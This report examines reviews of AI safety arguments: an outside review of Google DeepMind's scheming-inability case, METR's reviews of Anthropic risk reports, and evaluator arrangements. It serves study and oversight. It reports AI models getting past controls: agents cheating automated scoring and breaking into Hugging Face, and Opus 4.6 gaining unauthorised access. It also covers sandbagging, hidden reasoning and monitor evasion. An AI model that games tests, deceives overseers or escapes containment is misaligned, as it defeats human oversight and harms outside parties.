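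Nuclear inspectors have adopted these warnings too. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022) includes an appendix on the Nimrod shortcomings and traps. But similar warnings were available before the Nimrod safety case was written. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash reported in 2001, the year BAE Systems started work on it. A former railway inspector complained to the inquiry that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate.

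## An outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case

Six people worked through every step of the argument in a Google DeepMind safety case, although they had no power to approve or reject anything. By contrast, QinetiQ signed off the Nimrod safety case without reading the manufacturer's reports.

Google DeepMind's safety case argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro, an AI model Google launched in March 2025, could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. The reviewers published their assessment in April 2026 as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026). They found that the company's tests moderately supported some narrow claims about the model, but only weakly supported the broader claims that its safety argument needed.

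### What Google DeepMind argued

Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the case in May 2025, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. It addresses scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. Researchers call a system with such goals misaligned.

Proving that a model has no unintended goals is very hard, so Phuong and colleagues argued instead that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not scheme successfully even if it were misaligned. They reasoned that a model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness to cause severe harm by scheming. Their tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked both abilities, and lacking either one would be enough to make it safe.

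Stealth here means the ability to get around oversight without anyone noticing. A model has situational awareness if it knows that it is an AI model and something about how people are using it, and can act on those facts or look for more.

The company could not test these abilities by letting a model try to sabotage a real business, so it used simplified proxy tasks. Five tested stealth, including skills such as hiding the traces of an action and getting past a monitor. Eleven tested situational awareness, mostly by checking whether a model would notice a restriction in its software environment and remove it. (Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists only seven awareness tests, possibly because it describes an earlier version of the paper.) Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than people on the stealth tasks and failed the awareness tasks. Phuong and colleagues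 called their pass thresholds "somewhat arbitrary" and advised readers to take the human scores "with a pinch of salt".

Barrett and colleagues praise Google DeepMind for publishing a clear argument, releasing its tests and listing several weaknesses itself. Most public justifications for releasing AI models give a reviewer much less to examine.

### The team and Assurance 2.0

The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the project for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They had experience in safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and AI testing, but some had not worked on safety cases before. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The research organisation METR worked more closely with Anthropic when it reviewed the company's risk reports.

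The team used Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield, one of the paper's authors, developed with John Rushby. It uses the same structure of claims, arguments and evidence as the level crossing case, but requires the writer to justify each step between them. For example, a writer who splits a claim into three smaller ones has to explain why those three are enough.

The method also requires the author to look for defeaters and deal with each one. The aim is "indefeasible confidence", meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. At the crossing, the designer would have to answer the doubt about frost with timings from cold weather. If some doubt remained, somebody would have to estimate the risk, explain why it was acceptable and take responsibility for accepting it.

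The reviewers first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts, so that they would not influence each other too early. Then, as Leveson recommends, they tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy.

### Fixing the claim and the system

The first difficulty was finding out exactly what Google DeepMind had claimed. According to the diagram of its argument, the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". Read literally, that covers a misaligned model that causes a disaster without hiding anything, but the accompanying text was mostly about harm through scheming. The abstract used the weaker phrase "almost certainly incapable".

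The reviewers understood that the broad wording was deliberate, because the company assumed its oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not a model was scheming. Oversight is therefore one of the most important parts of the argument, but the paper does not explain who would check the model's work, how quickly they could intervene or who could shut the model down.

Phuong and colleagues did not define "severe harm" either. In another paper, Google DeepMind had left the exact threshold for society to decide. The reviewers replied that nobody can assess whether a system has a property that its developer has not defined. Drawing partly on British government guidance, they set their own threshold at more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

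The boundaries of the system were also unclear. Companies usually connect a language model to software that assembles its instructions, stores information between sessions and lets it run programs, and they may add monitors and human approval. The reviewers drew their own diagram of the system with eleven components, including the people who assign and approve work. By their account, Google DeepMind tested only one of them, the language model.

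This matters because the other components can supply information or abilities the model lacks. A model may be unable to work out where it is running, but someone may have put that information in its instructions. It may also be bad at planning a covert operation, but the surrounding software may break the work into small steps that each look harmless to a monitor.

Google DeepMind wrote that the case applied to "internal deployment". This could mean use by some of its own researchers or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services that billions of people use. An assessor would want far stronger evidence for use across Google.

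The case also applied only to Gemini 2.5 Pro and its immediate successors within four months, a limit that Google DeepMind did not tie to anything measurable. The reviewers pointed out that the company was meanwhile trying to make its models better at planning and at understanding their circumstances, because customers want those abilities. A higher speed limit at the level crossing would weaken its safety case, but that was only a possible future change, whereas an AI developer makes the equivalent change as part of its ordinary work. The review appeared almost a year after the case, which had probably expired on its own terms by then.

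### Routes to severe harm

Barrett and colleagues advise reviewers to make their own map of the routes to harm before studying the developer's. Dallas gives nuclear inspectors similar advice. The review team could follow this only in part, because everyone on it had already read Google DeepMind's paper. Google DeepMind had described three threats (sabotage of code, research and decisions) but had not published a full hazard log.

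Some of the reviewers' routes to harm begin long before the harm occurs. A misaligned model that helps write monitoring software could leave a small gap in it, and a more capable model could exploit that gap months later. The same gap could arise without bad intent if staff hand more and more of the work to an AI system and eventually understand the software too poorly to notice a fault.

Other routes lead to harm directly. In one scenario, an engineer gives a coding assistant access to systems close to live services. The assistant changes a setting, a colleague approves the change without seeing the danger, and a cloud service that airlines and hospitals rely on goes down. This requires the assistant to be good at writing code, but not to have stealth or situational awareness.

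This last scenario is a fair objection to the diagram's claim that the model could not cause severe harm, but a weaker one to the argument in the text, which was about scheming. The strongest objections to Google DeepMind's reasoning are routes in which a model schemes but needs less skill than the company assumed, because the surrounding software or careless staff compensate for what it lacks. The reviewers judged several such routes plausible but had no data on how often they occur.

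They then used the routes to decide how demanding to be. The possible harm was severe, many people could be exposed to it, and nobody could be sure of controlling it. In the car or aircraft industry, they wrote, such a system would face the strictest level of safety assurance.

### The CrowdStrike outage

Google DeepMind based its claim about stealth on a comparison with human employees. It reasoned that if normal oversight stops all but the most skilled people from causing severe harm, an AI system under similar oversight would have to be as good at hiding as those people to cause such harm. The company labelled the evidence for this "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short paragraph asserting that such oversight had worked in the past.

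The best counter-example the reviewers found was the CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024. CrowdStrike, a security company, sent its customers a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Estimated losses in the United Kingdom alone were around $2 billion or more, above the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. People with access to an important system made a bad change without hiding anything, and the usual checks did not stop it.

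The outage contradicts the premise as Google DeepMind worded it, since humans under ordinary oversight did cause severe harm. But it was an accident, and the company was concerned with deliberate sabotage. A defender of the original argument could say that a saboteur cannot count on the checks failing at the right moment and risks exposure if the attempt fails. The outage still shows that one harmful change can get past the checks without skilled deception, which is enough to put the burden of proof back on Google DeepMind.

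The number of attempts also matters. Suppose oversight catches 999 of every 1,000 harmful changes. A person who makes ten attempts has about a 1% chance of getting one through. An AI system that makes 1,000 attempts has a chance of

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

This assumes that each failed attempt looks like an ordinary mistake. Overseers who recognised sabotage would probably stop the system. Google DeepMind had acknowledged that AI systems may have more opportunities than people to cause harm, and so may need less stealth.

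The other historical examples are less useful. A faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012 sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million, less than half the reviewers' threshold. The reviewers also mention the French bank Société Générale, where a trader concealed unauthorised bets that cost the bank billions. The trader at least acted deliberately, but needed some skill to hide the bets.

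The evidence that scheming requires situational awareness was thin too. Google DeepMind described this claim as expert consensus and cited two works. The reviewers thought these showed that situational awareness matters for safety, but not how much of it a model would need to scheme. One of the works also discusses ways AI systems can go wrong without situational awareness.

### What the tests supported

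To judge the test results, the reviewers asked how much more likely each result would be if a claim were true than if it were false. This is the idea behind confirmation theory, and statisticians express it as a likelihood ratio:

P(result, if the claim is true) / P(result, if the claim is false).

A ratio near 1 means the result is weak evidence. The reviewers sorted the evidence into five categories, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation, instead of publishing ratios. They thought the numbers would be too subjective and the tests overlapped too much.

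In nine of the eleven awareness tests, a model could complete its task only if it realised that it had to change a configuration file. The claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably notice and remove restrictions of this kind is narrower than the claim that it lacks the situational awareness it would need to cause harm in real use.

To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose the model will fail one of these tests 95% of the time if either claim is true. If the narrow claim is false, the model is good at this task and might fail only 10% of the time. A failure then has a likelihood ratio of 9.5, so an assessor who began with even odds would become about 90% confident in the narrow claim.

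If the broad claim is false, the model is still quite likely to fail the tests. It might have the relevant awareness but stop too early or use its tools badly. Or it might gain that awareness only from detailed instructions or from memory built up over many sessions, neither of which the tests provided. If it would fail 60% of the time for such reasons, the ratio drops to about 1.6, and the assessor's confidence rises only from 50% to 61%.

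If the nine tests were independent, their ratios of 1.6 would multiply to more than 60, which would raise the assessor's confidence to about 98%. But if the tests repeat one pattern, a single weakness could make the model fail all of them, and the last eight results would add very little. Barrett and colleagues estimate that the eleven awareness tests amount to about three distinct ones. They call the evidence moderate for the narrow claim and weak for the broad one.

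The reviewers reached the same conclusion about stealth. Only two of the five stealth tests, one on hiding traces and the other on evading a monitor, gave meaningful support to Google DeepMind's claim. A third required a long strategy, so a model could fail it simply because it was bad at planning. The remaining two gave weak evidence against the claim. In one, models influenced people's decisions undetected between 35% and 56% of the time, although the reviewers thought this measured persuasion more than stealth.

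### Defeaters and counter-cases

Two reviewers each took one half of the argument, listed the defeaters for every step and then criticised each other's lists. Their published list has about 20 entries. Google DeepMind had already raised about half of them, including the possibility that commercial pressure might lead a developer to supervise AI systems less closely than people. The company deserves credit for this, since British nuclear inspectors expect designers to point out weaknesses. But it then said the case would hold for the near future, without estimating the remaining risks or explaining why they were acceptable.

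The reviewers built three counter-cases from the most serious doubts. A counter-case is a structured argument that a safety case does not justify its conclusion. It does not have to show that the system will cause harm.

One counter-case about the use of tests is that a model might sandbag, deliberately doing badly so that people underestimate it. Google DeepMind had acknowledged this possibility but had not ruled it out. Sandbagging is a particular problem for a test of situational awareness, because a model that knew it was being tested would have the means and a motive to fail.

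Sandbagging could also undermine both halves of the company's argument at once, which rail and nuclear engineers would call a common cause failure. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the model lacks stealth and 90% confident that it lacks situational awareness. If the two judgements could be wrong only for unrelated reasons, the assessor could be 99% confident that the model lacks at least one. If sandbagging would make both wrong together, that confidence stays at 90%.

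The reviewers also wanted proof that the model had not sandbagged, which probably no developer could give. They more reasonably asked what the company had done to detect sandbagging or to draw out hidden abilities.

Another counter-case is about oversight. AI systems can work faster than people and produce more than anyone has time to read. Many copies of one model may share a fault, and human reviewers get tired or come to trust a system that has usually been right. If AI systems also help write the monitors, oversight is no longer independent of the systems it checks.

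The last counter-case is that testing a product is never enough, because an assessor also needs evidence about the organisation. This includes whether people use the version that engineers tested, who can veto a release and whether staff can report problems safely. British nuclear inspectors likewise want evidence about both the finished software and how it was developed. Boeing's safety assessment covered an earlier version of MCAS, and an AI developer that updates its model between major releases could make the same mistake.

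### How much the review can tell anyone

The safety case's purpose is unclear. Gemini 2.5 Pro launched without a safety report, according to Fortune (2025), and the case came out a little over a month later. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) covers the political reaction to the delayed report. The model's official documentation cited the case, which suggests the case had some role in how Google DeepMind judged the risk. But in September 2025, the company's policy on severe risks, the *Frontier Safety Framework*, still described its approach to misalignment as exploratory. It gave only illustrative capability levels, without explicit criteria for accepting the risk.

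The reviewers judged the case as if it had supported a decision to deploy. By that standard, the lack of a hazard log or a defined system is a serious fault, though it would be normal in an exploratory research paper. Their findings are good evidence that the published case could not justify a deployment on its own. They do not show that Google DeepMind deployed the model unsafely, because the company may have had evidence that it did not publish.

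Some findings also reflect the conventions of the reviewers' method more than any danger. The guidance they used discourages arguments of the form "the model lacks A or lacks B", and they recommended showing that it lacks both. But the original form is valid if severe harm requires both abilities. A better objection is that a model with only one of them might still cause harm, for example by persuading staff to relax their checks. Showing that it lacks both would then provide some protection if the assessment of either ability were wrong.

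It is hard to tell how much Assurance 2.0 itself contributed. Many of the main concerns were already in the notes from the first reading, and the more experienced reviewers spotted them more easily. Studying the method the week before may have helped the team, but an experienced assessor might have found the undefined terms and the missing system description in a few days. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that, with closer contact, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information. Instead, they spent part of their four person-months reconstructing it.

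The formal weighing of evidence was also partly disappointing. The two people who did it found it made them examine the tests carefully from several angles, but the results were "not directly useful". They recommend formal weighing only if time permits. The most useful discovery, that nine tests repeated one pattern, came from reading the tests closely, which a reviewer could do without any theory of confirmation.

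There is no evidence yet on whether the reviewers' objections were right. One team's review of a real safety case can show only that its objections are reasonable. The Cambrian and Nimrod investigators could trace a known failure back through the paperwork, but here there is no known failure to trace. If Gemini 2.5 Pro never causes severe harm, that will not prove the safety case was sound, because the model may never have been misaligned. A researcher could test the review method more directly by planting known flaws in a safety case and comparing how many of them different teams find.

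The team also had an interest in finding that outside review is worthwhile, and one member had helped create the method. They were still fair to Google DeepMind, and attributed the gaps to the state of the whole field.

### What Google DeepMind did next

The published review records no comments from Google DeepMind on the draft, and the company does not appear to have replied in public. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes the company's safety team's work over the previous two years without mentioning the review. According to the summary, the stealth and awareness tests measure what a model could do without monitoring, and whether it could evade a monitor on tasks that require difficult reasoning.

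The reviewers also report that Google DeepMind used these tests to assess Gemini 3 Pro for its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*, published in November 2025. Whatever the status of the original case, its tests were by then part of a formal risk assessment, so the reviewers' stricter standard is more appropriate for any later argument that relies on those tests.

The review team examined version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework. On 17 April 2026, ten days before the date on the review, the company issued version 3.1, which has a "tracked capability level" for stealth and situational awareness. Shah and Farquhar describe tracked capability levels as covering less severe risks, with lighter governance obligations. The company may have seen a draft of the review by then, but there is no sign that it made the change in response.

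Google DeepMind has since put more emphasis on catching bad behaviour. It says that it monitors the written reasoning and actions of Gemini 4 Argon, announced in September 2026, and stops the model when necessary. A safety case based on monitoring would have to show how often the monitors miss something, how quickly they can stop the model, and whether earlier Gemini models helped to write the monitors, but not that the model is incapable of scheming.

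## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The six people who reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case worked from published documents. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has seen much more of the evidence at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. It agreed each time that the risk of catastrophe was low, though in one review it judged that Anthropic's own evidence did not establish this.

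### What a risk report claims

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the first of these reports, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for duties that Anthropic might take on under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks. They concluded that the models then in use posed a very low, but not fully negligible, risk of acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe.

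They considered nine ways this could happen. A model might, for example, hide weaknesses in code, poison the training data of its successors or distort decisions inside a government. Three general claims counted against all nine: Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, it could not reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next.

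Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report is close to a safety case, with a main claim, supporting claims, evidence and a stated scope. A LessWrong post, *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, calls it the first of its kind from a model developer, although Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro had appeared five months earlier. Later reports are far longer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) runs to 186 pages, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026). The report has eight main claims about misalignment alone, a list of limitations and a review of the argument by Claude.

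A risk report also differs from a safety case in rail or nuclear power. A safety case covers one installation for a stated use, and somebody has to accept it before the installation opens. Anthropic's reports cover the models it had on a certain date, most of them already in use, and nobody outside the company has to accept them. The reports also end in a grade, such as "very low" or "low", rather than a number. The British nuclear inspectors could object that the claim for one of the UK EPR's computer platforms was ten times too ambitious, but a reviewer can't make that kind of objection to a grade.

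### The pilot review

Anthropic gave a small METR team a draft of the pilot report on 20 August 2025. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) came out ten weeks later, on the same day as the final report. The team had read the unredacted text, Anthropic's internal review of it and samples of data from the company's tests of the model's behavior.

METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of ten assumptions it wanted to rely on. One was that nothing in training had made the model's chain of thought misleading. The chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, which people can monitor. Training that penalises a model for writing down bad intentions may teach it to leave them out. Anthropic first replied that it had put negligible pressure of this kind on Opus 4. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure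 might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. The assessor on the Cambrian line had closed the finding after getting a similarly doubtful answer to a good question.

Other checks were weaker. METR wanted to compare the checklist answers with what employees believed, so Anthropic asked for volunteers and let the team contact staff privately. The team interviewed only one employee before publication and noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one employee can't know much about all ten assumptions. The team also couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

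METR and Anthropic disagreed mainly about hidden reasoning. Anthropic argued that a model planning something complicated would have to write the plan down, where monitors could read it. METR replied that keeping quiet about a bad goal is simple enough that a model might learn in training to do it without any written reasoning. Recognising a test might be just as simple, in which case Anthropic's behavioural tests were less reassuring than the report suggested. METR still thought serious hidden misalignment unlikely, because Opus 4 had limited abilities and earlier models had given little cause for alarm.

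METR also questioned an experiment in which auditors had to find a flaw that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. The auditors succeeded, but the flaw was broad and showed up often, so their success was little evidence that Anthropic would catch something rare or subtle.

METR grades its objections as minor, significant or critical. A significant issue raises real doubt about a claim, and a critical one calls the main conclusion into question. An earlier draft of the review had 17 minor and six significant issues. After Anthropic's revisions and further discussion, nine minor and three significant issues remained.

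### A survey of 16 employees

The next review, of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, was quicker. METR received the report on 11 February 2026 and sent Anthropic a draft review two weeks later. Anthropic revised the report by 3 March, removing two significant issues and six minor ones. METR published reviews of both versions on 12 March, so readers could see what the first version had lacked.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it is more critical of the argument. For three of the eight routes to catastrophe, Anthropic's argument relied on its alignment assessment, a set of tests for bad goals and behaviour. If the model could tell that the test scenarios were artificial, the argument would be weaker for all three routes at once, which is another case of the common cause problem. In tests by METR and others,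 recent Claude models had sometimes cheated, deceived or got past monitors, and METR took this as a sign that other misbehaviour might have gone unnoticed.

METR recommended that Anthropic monitor nearly all of its staff's sessions with Claude Code, its programming tool, instead of about 10%. Even a perfect monitor that checks one session in ten has only a 10% chance of catching a harmful act that happens once, compared with about 88% for one that happens in 20 separate sessions. Partial monitoring is therefore much better at finding repeated behavior than rare events.

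Anthropic had very little evidence about the upper limit of Opus 4.6's abilities, because the model did too well on most of the company's tests of autonomous work for the tests to show that limit. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and reported that none of them thought the model could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

Of the 16, three had at first thought it likely and two had thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It did not follow up in the same way with those who gave the reassuring answer.

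METR returned to the survey when it reviewed a different document, the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. The review took nine weeks, from 6 March to 8 May. In that section, Anthropic argued that its models could not yet automate research and development, and so could not cause a catastrophe by speeding it up. This time METR saw the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists several faults.

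The lowest answer employees could choose was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would have produced the same result as 16 who each put it at 1%. Employees were told in the survey's title and opening that Anthropic would use it to decide whether to rule out a higher risk level, and were asked in one table about abilities "we don't expect to see". METR doubted that people can judge such things well in any case, because programmers in its own experiments had badly misjudged the effect of AI on their work.

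Anthropic also mistakenly counted one of the five employees as a no, although that employee had never directly answered the question after the follow-up. METR's March review repeated the claim that all five had changed their minds. METR found the error only when it asked about the same evidence a second time, in more detail, and it expected Anthropic to correct the public report.

METR also objected to Anthropic's reasoning that the risk was low because AI could not fully automate research. Progress could still become dangerously fast if AI systems did all the programming, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction.

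### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the argument

METR judged in May that the evidence in the February report was inadequate, and that on this evidence alone it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence from outside the report. METR had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the public had used the model for months without any credible account of it automating a dangerous field of research.

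This is reasonable evidence about the model's ability, because many users were trying to get as much work as possible out of it, and some would probably have boasted if it could replace a laboratory. It is much weaker evidence about hidden goals. In March, METR had also been somewhat reassured by several weeks of public use without a major incident. But a model that causes an average of one major incident a year has about a 91% chance of causing none in five weeks.

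In January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems during a cybersecurity test. The test was supposed to be a simulation, but someone had misconfigured it and left it connected to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company found the incident only in August, while collecting transcripts to give to METR. Anthropic had already found three similar incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. After finding this one, it searched about 481 million and found no others as serious.

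The January incident happened in a test, so METR's statement about public use was still correct. But a lack of known incidents is reassuring only if somebody has looked hard for them. In its 2025 review, METR had recommended that Anthropic put more effort into finding and recording incidents.

Evidence from public use also arrives too late for the decision to release a model, so a reviewer of an unreleased model would have to work without it. METR wrote that without this evidence, it would have asked for much more information and might have graded some issues as critical.

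### The August 2026 report

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026. It raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* (2026). The report mainly covered Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model Anthropic was using internally.

METR reviewed two sections. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight, since they had only the internal version of the report to work from. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methodology but agreed that the risk was low.

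METR reviewed the section on automated research with access to a private version of the report and extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

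The finding is awkward for Anthropic because its February report had accepted that if the company became less sure that its models could not automate research, its risk reports would have to be more comprehensive. Anthropic's judgement of its models' ability therefore affects how much evidence it has to produce, much as Boeing's grading of an MCAS failure determined what it had to prove. METR published the finding 113 days after the date it refers to. By then, according to its *Updates* page, METR had already issued a summary of its tests of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

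None of the five reviews could have delayed the models they covered, because Anthropic was already using or selling them. Only the pilot report came out together with its review.

### Who paid and who could stop publication

Anthropic started each review by giving METR the material. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the company's directors, can also request an outside review of a risk report. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that it had not done so for the August report.

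METR takes no payment for this work, though AI companies give it free access to their models, according to METR's *Featured Research*. It can afford to refuse payment because donors fund it. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in new commitments over six months. This arrangement creates less of a conflict of interest than the one in rail, where the company seeking approval normally pays its assessor, but it depends on donors continuing to give.

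| Review published | What METR saw besides the risk report | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Internal review, test data, written answers, one staff interview | Checked it before publication, made no changes |
| March 2026 | Internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Could redact or veto; METR reworded one minor point |
| May 2026 | Survey questions, internal monitoring results, internal review | Could redact or veto; did neither |
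| 20 October 2026 | Nothing | Could redact or veto; did neither |
| 5 November 2026 | Extensive internal data | Could redact; METR could disclose that it had |

A veto can affect a review even if nobody uses it, since reviewers know a harsh draft may never be published. Anthropic reduced this problem in the March and May reviews by letting METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if one had been withheld. METR described the veto as a feature of the pilot stage and wanted future agreements to cover only redactions.

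Confidentiality also affected which objections readers saw. METR dropped or downgraded several after Anthropic sent it private explanations. In one case, METR had asked why Opus 4.6 refused AI safety research requests less often than earlier models. Anthropic gave METR a reason that is still not public, and METR withdrew the objection. British nuclear inspectors may also accept an engineer's word, except on central points.

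### The attack on Hugging Face

Reviewers of AI safety arguments rarely find out whether they focused on the right risks. An incident in July 2026 provided a test, though it involved OpenAI rather than Anthropic. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, using tens of thousands of agents, which are copies of a model that work through a task on their own. Its controls were supposed to keep the agents off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got past those controls and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

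OpenAI had also meant to isolate the agents from one another. But they all installed software from the same internal server, which was not designed to keep its users apart, and some noticed traces of the others there. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the server to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and they looked together for ways to cheat the automatic scoring. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scoring worked.

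Thousands of supposedly separate test environments therefore depended on one server, like the level crossing's two sensors with their shared power supply.

The investigators, two from METR and one from the research group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment but accepted model access worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded its plans for repairs and the break-in to its own infrastructure. It could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. When the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back and gave them more, including about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning. The investigators had far too much material to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

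Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge worrying that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. They say this affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, but not their main conclusions. Boeing's delegates had worried about their pay and careers. METR's staff depend on OpenAI for access, though not for pay or careers.

There appears to be no public record of an outside reviewer checking before July whether these test environments were really isolated. METR's list of its work includes tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and a three-week attempt to defeat Anthropic's monitoring systems in March. METR did not publish a similar exercise on OpenAI's monitoring until October. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came closest to such a review. This pilot assessed the risks from developers' internal use of AI and documented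 dozens of incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR acknowledged that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

A reviewer with the right remit could have asked which services the isolated environments shared, without waiting for an accident. But the reviewer might have found the shared server and judged it harmless, because hardly anyone expected hundreds of agents to organise themselves through it. Even one of the investigators, who knew the field well, titled her account *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

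### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Later that month both companies signed a White House accord that includes a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports.

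Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work, and the two companies already had a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

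The arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October, goes further. Six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish about risks, incidents and company practices. It can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to these without revealing what was redacted. The biosecurity group SecureBio has a lower tier of access and needs approval to publish.

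Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks but admits the parallel is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The biggest difference is that a bank examiner reports to an authority that can give the bank orders, whereas METR's staff report to METR and, through its publications, to the public. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced that evaluators can delay a model.

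In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. That fear would make an evaluator's interviews with staff less useful, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

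On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise, because each evaluator gets only what its assessment needs. Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI testing four claims, including that training did not reward models for working against their developer and that monitors would detect it if they did. This is closer to the work of a rail or nuclear assessor than a general test of abilities is, because OpenAI has stated the claims in advance and Apollo will look for evidence against each.

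Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but may not redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it in some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

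## Which practices and weaknesses carry over to frontier AI

Apollo can examine OpenAI's claims because the two have a contract. From January 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. California has passed two laws on who may work as an AI auditor, the European Union relies mainly on a voluntary code, and six companies have signed a pledge at the White House. A rail or nuclear assessor would recognise much of this, including several practices that have caused problems before.

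### The new rules

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually known as SB 315, puts its main duties on companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

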